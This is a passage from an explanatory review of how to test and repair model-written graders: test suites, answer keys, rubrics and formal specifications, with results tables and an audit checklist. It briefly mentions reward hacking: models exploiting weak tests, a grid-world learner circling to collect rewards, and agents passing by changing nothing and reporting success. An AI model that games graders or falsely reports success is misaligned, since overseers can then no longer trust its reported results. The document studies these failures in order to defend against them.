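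Zhang repeated the design with two other small models and found similar reward patterns. False acceptances didn't grow in 800-step runs on those models either, although the three runs for Llama-3.2-1B were too few to rule out a moderate increase. On held-out tasks with weak tests, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, but the second did better. The experiment can't show whether larger models trained for longer would find and exploit such weaknesses.

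Other experiments confirm that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Zhang cites two studies on this. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that random error rates of up to 15% did little harm to training. Egashira and colleagues (2026) made a grader consistently accept certain wrong answers in arithmetic tasks, and the results ranged from an early plateau to a complete collapse, depending on which wrong answers were rewarded. Model-written reward code can have a similar effect, as when a learner in the grid world collected rewards by walking in circles.

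Most faulty test suites written by models reject correct programs, which is the opposite of the problem with MBPP's. If a suite rejects every attempt at a task, all the rewards are 0. GRPO learns from differences between the rewards, so the task contributes nothing to training. This wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model a mistake. The harm could be greater if the suites fail mainly on harder tasks, because the model would then practise mostly easy ones. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang trained a model on test suites of this kind.

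### Errors that do little, and errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain mathematically why some errors have little effect and why a few can speed learning up. They study a simplified model with one question and a fixed set of possible answers. Each answer has a score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. When the answers are unrelated to one another, the score of an answer y changes at the rate

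π(y) × (reward of y − average reward)

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives y. An answer therefore gains quickly if it is both common and better than average. A rare answer changes slowly even if its reward is high.

A wrong reward therefore makes hardly any difference if the model almost never gives the answer being rewarded. For example, a key that omits 51 is harmless to a model that never answers 51. A wrong reward also does little harm if it is below the average reward at the start of training and the answer isn't one of the best, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. This second case doesn't cover a key that omits a fully correct answer, so the effect of that omission depends on how often the model would have given the answer.

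The beneficial errors involve mediocre answers. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer with probability 0.02, a mediocre one with probability 0.48 and a useless one with probability 0.50, and the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.26. The excellent answer's score grows at 0.02 × 0.74, or 0.015, and the mediocre answer's at 0.48 × 0.24, or 0.115. The mediocre answer's score therefore grows almost eight times as fast, and the model can settle on that answer for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long.

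Suppose a faulty grader gives the mediocre answer 0. The average reward drops to 0.02, the excellent answer's score grows at about 0.020, and the mediocre answer's score falls. The grader is less accurate than before, but it steers the model towards the best answer. By the same reasoning, a grader can also do harm by giving a poor answer a moderately high reward, because training can stall around that answer even when better ones would earn more.

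This effect requires at least three levels of quality, so it can't make a missing answer helpful when every answer is either right or wrong. It is more relevant to rubrics and to test suites that give partial credit. Shang and colleagues report that rewarding partly correct outputs can hold a model back if it produces them much more often than fully correct ones. A stricter grader may then be better for training, but only if the model sometimes produces a fully correct output. Otherwise, every reward is 0 and the model has nothing to learn from.

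## How can a model-written grader be tested and repaired?

Developers can find many grading errors before they affect a score or a training run. The basic method is to run the grader on probes, which are outputs the developer already knows are correct or wrong.

### Testing suites on a known-correct program

Chen and colleagues tried a simple version of this on the HumanEval+ test suites from the earlier experiments. They ran each suite on the benchmark's reference implementation and discarded the suite if the reference failed. They then measured the remaining suites on the pool of other correct and wrong programs:

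| Model that wrote the suites | False rejection, all suites | Suites kept | False rejection, kept suites | Wrong programs caught, kept suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.9% | 34.8% | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4% | 20.1% | 5.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.1% | 26.8% | 2.5% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 39.0% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.1% | 21.3% | 0.7% | 77.0% |
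| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

The false rejection rate fell from 58–95% to about 5% or less. The paper's abstract gives the starting range as 58–92%, which leaves out Mistral-7B. However, only 5% to 39% of the suites passed, so most were lost.

Testing each suite on the reference solution alone is enough here because most suites are either sound or badly broken. For each Qwen model, the share of suites that accept the reference is within about three percentage points of the share of correct programs that its suites accept overall. This is the expected pattern if suites that reject the reference also reject almost all other correct programs.

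Running one correct program through every test suite catches more of the bad suites when they reject all correct programs than when they reject only some. Suppose 70 of 100 suites reject every correct program and the other 30 reject 2% of them. A single correct program would expose all 70 bad suites, and the remaining suites would wrongly reject 2% of correct programs. If the 70 bad suites each rejected only half of the correct programs, about 35 of them would accept the test program, and the remaining suites would wrongly reject about 28% of correct programs on average.

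Submitting one correct answer is a good way to test a test suite but a poor way to test an answer key, because a faulty key can still accept most correct answers. For example, the number key that omits 35, 51 and 70 accepts 26 of the 29 correct answers, so a single correct answer will probably pass without exposing the omissions.

A correct program from the pool can serve as the probe in place of the reference implementation. When Chen and colleagues used one such program, they kept 23.8% of the 14B model's test suites, with a false rejection rate of 1.3%. When they required a suite to accept three such programs, they kept 21.3%, without further improvement.

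Running a test suite on a correct program can only reveal that the suite is too strict. A suite with no working tests accepts every program, including the correct one, and so did a quarter of the Mistral-7B suites that passed this check. To find such suites, the developer also needs to run them on wrong programs.

### Replacing wrong expected outputs

Discarding a whole test suite because of one miscalculated value is wasteful. In the word-counting example, a developer can run a correct program on the nine-word sentence and replace the miscounted 8 with the program's output, 9.

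Chen and colleagues automated this repair by replacing every wrong expected value with the reference implementation's output, then running the reference on the suite again. They never deleted a test, because a smaller suite is easier to pass but checks less. They also measured the repaired suites on programs not used in the repair, since a suite corrected with the reference's outputs will tend to accept the reference.

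The repair raised the usable share of Qwen2.5-14B's suites from 20.7% to 69.0%. These suites came from a stricter prompt than the ones in the table. False rejections rose only from 1.0% to 3.6%, and the catch rate stayed at about 95%.

Repair multiplied the number of usable test suites by 3.3 for Qwen2.5-14B, 4.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.6 for Mistral-7B. The models that were worst at writing suites gained most because they had the most broken suites to recover. Of the few Mistral-7B suites that passed without repair, 43% accepted every program. No suite in the larger, repaired set accepted every program, and together the suites in that set caught all the wrong programs in the pool.

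Replacing expected values can't remove a requirement that the model invented. For example, a test that checks whether the word-counting function raises an error when given a number has no expected value to correct. Every suite by the 14B model that still failed after the repair contained such a test. Disabling those tests would have made 81.9% of the suites usable, but Chen and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit because it depends on removing tests rather than correcting them.

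The false rejection rates also look better than they should, because two Qwen models wrote the programs in the pool. The 14B model's unrepaired suites wrongly rejected 6.4% of correct programs from three other model families, compared with 1.0% of those in the pool. Switching from the pool to these other programs also raised the rate for repaired suites, from 3.6% to 7.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, from 3.5% to 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.9% to 16.1% for Mistral-7B. Even the highest of these rates is far below those for untested suites, but a grader that wrongly rejects a sixth of correct programs could still distort a comparison between models.

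Both methods need a correct program, and writing one for a new task may be the whole problem. Working out the correct output for a single input by hand is easier, but it tests much less. A developer who has a correct program may not need the repair, because the program could supply all the expected outputs from the start, as in LiveCodeBench. The repair is most useful for existing test suites. Chen and colleagues tested it only on HumanEval+, whose functions are short.

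### Filtering a model's own answers

Chen and colleagues found little benefit from having a model correct its own work without a reference. In their method, described in the section on reasoning, a model pools ten of its own lists and then judges every entry. They predicted that this would substantially improve F1 at every model size, but only the 14B model improved, and only slightly.

Part of the problem comes from the design, because the filter can only remove entries from the pool. The finished key therefore can't have higher recall than the pool, and the pools contained between 42.5% and 54.8% of the acceptable answers.

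This limit doesn't explain why the scores fell. A perfect filter would have given the 7B model an F1 of up to 2 × 0.548 / 1.548, or 0.71, compared with 0.229 for a single list. The actual filter raised the precision of the pool only from 0.100 to 0.161. The model had judged prepared candidates much better, but here it had to judge its own guesses, many of which were probably near misses.

How bad the filter was depends on which task the experiment used. It was almost certainly the synonym task, although the paper's results table names the word lists. The scores point to synonyms, as noted earlier, and a separate experiment supports this. In that experiment, which did use the word lists, the three larger models reached a recall of 0.65 to 0.80 by pooling only eight lists, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 here with ten. If the task was synonyms, some of the kept words that were counted as wrong may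 be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, which would make the true precision higher than 0.161.

### Agreement between tests and programs

Another way to manage without a reference is to have a model write several programs as well as the tests, and look for agreement between them. Taherkhani and colleagues developed one such method, ConVerTest.

The model first writes the tests without expected outputs, completes each one several times, and keeps the most common completion. Separately, it writes several candidate programs. It then writes and answers questions about possible faults in each program, and revises the code if it finds a problem.

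The method then runs every program on every test and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. Each group gets a score:

score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

A program from the highest-scoring group serves as a substitute for the reference, and the method discards every test that this program fails.

Suppose the model writes five tests for the word-counting function. Three have ordinary sentences and correct expected outputs, one has two spaces between "red" and "blue" and an expected output of 2, and one has the miscounted 8. Four programs split the text correctly and pass all but the miscounted test, so their group scores 4 tests × √(4 programs) = 8. One program counts the gap between adjacent spaces as a word and passes only the three ordinary tests, so it scores 3 tests × √(1 program) = 3. The correct group has the higher score, so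 the method discards the miscounted test.

The share of valid tests, judged by the benchmarks' reference implementations, rose in every case:

| Benchmark | Model | Valid tests before filtering | Valid tests after filtering | Valid tests that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-5 mini | 72% | 86% | 95% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Gemma 12B | 51% | 90% | 90% |
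| LBPP | GPT-5 mini | 77% | 84% | 96% |
| LBPP | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 73% | 88% | 93% |
| LBPP | Gemma 12B | 53% | 84% | 89% |

Filtering lowered the share of deliberately altered programs that the suites caught by at most two percentage points, so it removed few tests that were needed to catch them. When the researchers skipped the step in which the model questions and revises its programs, the substitute reference was wrong more often, so the method discarded more valid tests.

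Agreement is weaker evidence than a known-correct program, because programs can agree on a mistake. In the example, suppose nine programs instead of one had the fault with adjacent spaces. Their group would score 3 × √9 = 9, which is higher than the correct group's 8. The method would then discard the test with two spaces, the only one that can expose the fault. This failure is most likely when a description is easy to misread, since the same model writes both the programs and the tests.

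ConVerTest makes a suite much better, but the remaining errors still make it unsafe to reject every program that fails a single test. By the earlier calculation, only about a third of ten-test suites are free of errors when 90% of tests are valid.

### Translating a specification back into English

A formal specification avoids miscalculated outputs, but it can describe the wrong behavior. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that should remove the first element of an array, but whose specification requires the result to contain every element except the last. Software can prove that a program meets this specification, but the proof does not show that the specification is wrong.

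Their tool, also called claimcheck, uses two model calls. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement. The second compares the translation with the requirement and decides whether they guarantee the same thing. Hiding the requirement matters because a model given "remove the front element" may read that meaning into the specification even when it isn't there.

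Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. Dafny specifications describe programs, and those in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq state mathematical theorems. The benchmark also includes 1,029 specifications that the researchers had rewritten without changing their meaning, so a judge can't score well merely by noticing that somebody has edited the text. The scores average the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected:

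| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because claimcheck's judge also receives the list. The separate translation gains 4 to 6 points over that row, mostly by accepting more of the faithful specifications. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful specifications, compared with 95.9% for the single call, so a developer who mainly fears lenient specifications might prefer the single call there.

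The tool's benefit may not last as models improve. In a comparison of four judges that also saw the specification, the tool helped the weakest by up to 27 points and the strongest not at all. The benchmark's errors are also cruder than many that a model would make, because more than half of the unfaithful specifications are theorems that a program negated.

The same idea could be useful for other graders. A model could describe what a test suite or checker accepts without seeing the task, and a second model could check that description for conditions that are not in the task. This might reveal an invented requirement, such as the ValueError for malformed brackets. However, Amster and colleagues tested the idea only on formal specifications.

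### Auditing a benchmark's graders

Probes are useful only if their labels are right. Yin and colleagues used six checks to audit both their hidden cases and the original benchmarks' graders:

| Check | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Replay | Run the grader on every case and compare its verdict with the label that the case received when somebody constructed it |
| Repeatability | Run the same case again from the same starting state and confirm that the verdict does not change |
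| Provenance | Link each recorded verdict to the exact versions of the case and the grader |
| Consistent labels | Look for cases that give the grader identical information but have opposite labels |
| Trivial graders | Confirm that the cases expose a grader that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution |
| Mutation | Change one check in the grader and confirm that the verdict on at least one case changes |

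Replay and repeatability checks can reveal faults in the grader. The checks with trivial graders and mutations test whether the cases are varied enough. Suppose a checker for a refund task verifies the amount and the customer's confirmation. If deleting the confirmation check changes no verdict, the cases include no attempt that skipped the confirmation, and they would miss a grader that lacked this check. Yin and colleagues applied 1,410 such changes across the tasks they kept, and the cases detected all of them.

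The 45 dropped tasks made up 17% of the original 267. Thirty-five came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. The other two Terminal-Bench tasks were dropped because one grader treated a browser crash or timeout as proof that a web page was safe, and the other gave opposite verdicts on the same attempt.

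In five function-call tasks, the answer key conflicted with the task's rules on when a solver may leave out an optional argument. The last three exclusions were SWE-bench tasks whose grader misread some test output and gave full credit to an empty report, so a patch that changed nothing passed.

A single bug in shared software caused 35 of the 45 exclusions, so the 17% figure is a poor measure of how often individual graders are wrong. The bug also shows that reading a grader's tests is not enough, because the fault may lie in the software that runs them.

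Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can miss an error if the person who labels a case and the person who wrote the grader misunderstood the task in the same way. The grader's verdict will then match the label on replay. The researchers went back to the task's requirements to settle disagreements, so a shared misunderstanding would not have prompted them to check.

### How many probes are needed?

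The number of probes depends on how much error the developer can tolerate. Suppose a grader rejects a share r of correct outputs. The chance that it accepts n independently chosen correct outputs in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest r that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all n probes pass, the 95% upper bound on the false rejection rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact formula gives bounds of 26% for 10 probes, 5% for 60, and 1% for 300.

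A single probe gives a bound of 95%, which seems to contradict its success on the test suites. The results differ because the formula assumes nothing about the grader, while Chen and colleagues had evidence about hundreds of similar suites, nearly all of them very good or very bad. A developer testing a new kind of grader lacks that evidence.

The bound applies only to outputs like the probes, and only if the probes are independent. Suppose 60 correct programs are five programs, each copied twelve times with different variable names. A suite that accepts one copy will almost certainly accept the rest, so the 60 passes provide about as much evidence as five, and the bound is 45% rather than 5%. Programs by related models are less alike than that, but the higher false-rejection rates on other models' programs show that testing with similar programs can miss many false rejections. Probes from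 several models and from people are better than many from one source.

If a grader fails a probe, the developer should correct the grader and then test it on new probes, because rerunning the old ones shows only that the known fault is gone.

The same calculation works for false acceptance. If a grader is tested on 60 independent wrong outputs and rejects them all, the 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate is about 5% for the kinds of errors tested. Testing the grader on correct outputs doesn't measure this rate.

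### Testing valid alternatives and wrong outputs

Yin and colleagues recommend that developers trace each of a grader's conditions to the task, then test each condition with one output that varies something the task permits and another that breaks something the task requires. They did not test whether this advice leads to better graders, but it addresses the faults they found. In one case, a checker for a DNA-analysis task treated a missing optional argument as empty, although the tool's documentation gave it a default value. The agent's self-tests did not expose the mistake because every correct solution in them supplied the argument.

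Their categories of hidden cases suggest a practical procedure. Take the checker from the first section that decides whether an agent has cancelled a flight booking:

1. List the checker's conditions and find the part of the task, the tool descriptions or the company's policy that justifies each one. Remove or question any condition without a source.
2. Run the finished checker on a complete, correct cancellation. If it crashes or runs out of time, fix that first, because a failure to run is not a verdict on the solution.
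3. Vary what the task leaves open. The agent might find the booking by name instead of by number, look up the fare rules along the way, leave out an optional argument, or word its final message differently. The checker should accept all of these.
4. Break one requirement at a time. The agent might do nothing, cancel only one of two passengers, cancel the flight on the wrong date, or cancel the right booking and alter another. It might also change nothing and report success. The checker should reject all of these.
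5. Disable each condition in turn and rerun the cases. If no verdict changes, add a wrong output that only that condition would catch.
6. Correct the checker and repeat the test with new cases, preferably from a different source. Record false rejections and false acceptances separately, with the number of independent cases behind each rate.

For an answer key, the third step means collecting answers from several people or models and judging the ones the key rejects, since a review that only deletes entries can't find missing answers. If a rule written in code can decide which answers are correct, it is simpler to replace the key's list with that rule. For a rubric, the fourth step means writing flawed answers that meet every criterion, as in the search methods described earlier.

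A developer can't feasibly prepare sixty independent cases of each kind by hand for every task in a large training set. It takes less work to run one correct and one wrong output through every grader and to test a random sample of graders thoroughly. The developer can use the sample to estimate how common the remaining faults are, but not to identify the faulty graders outside it.
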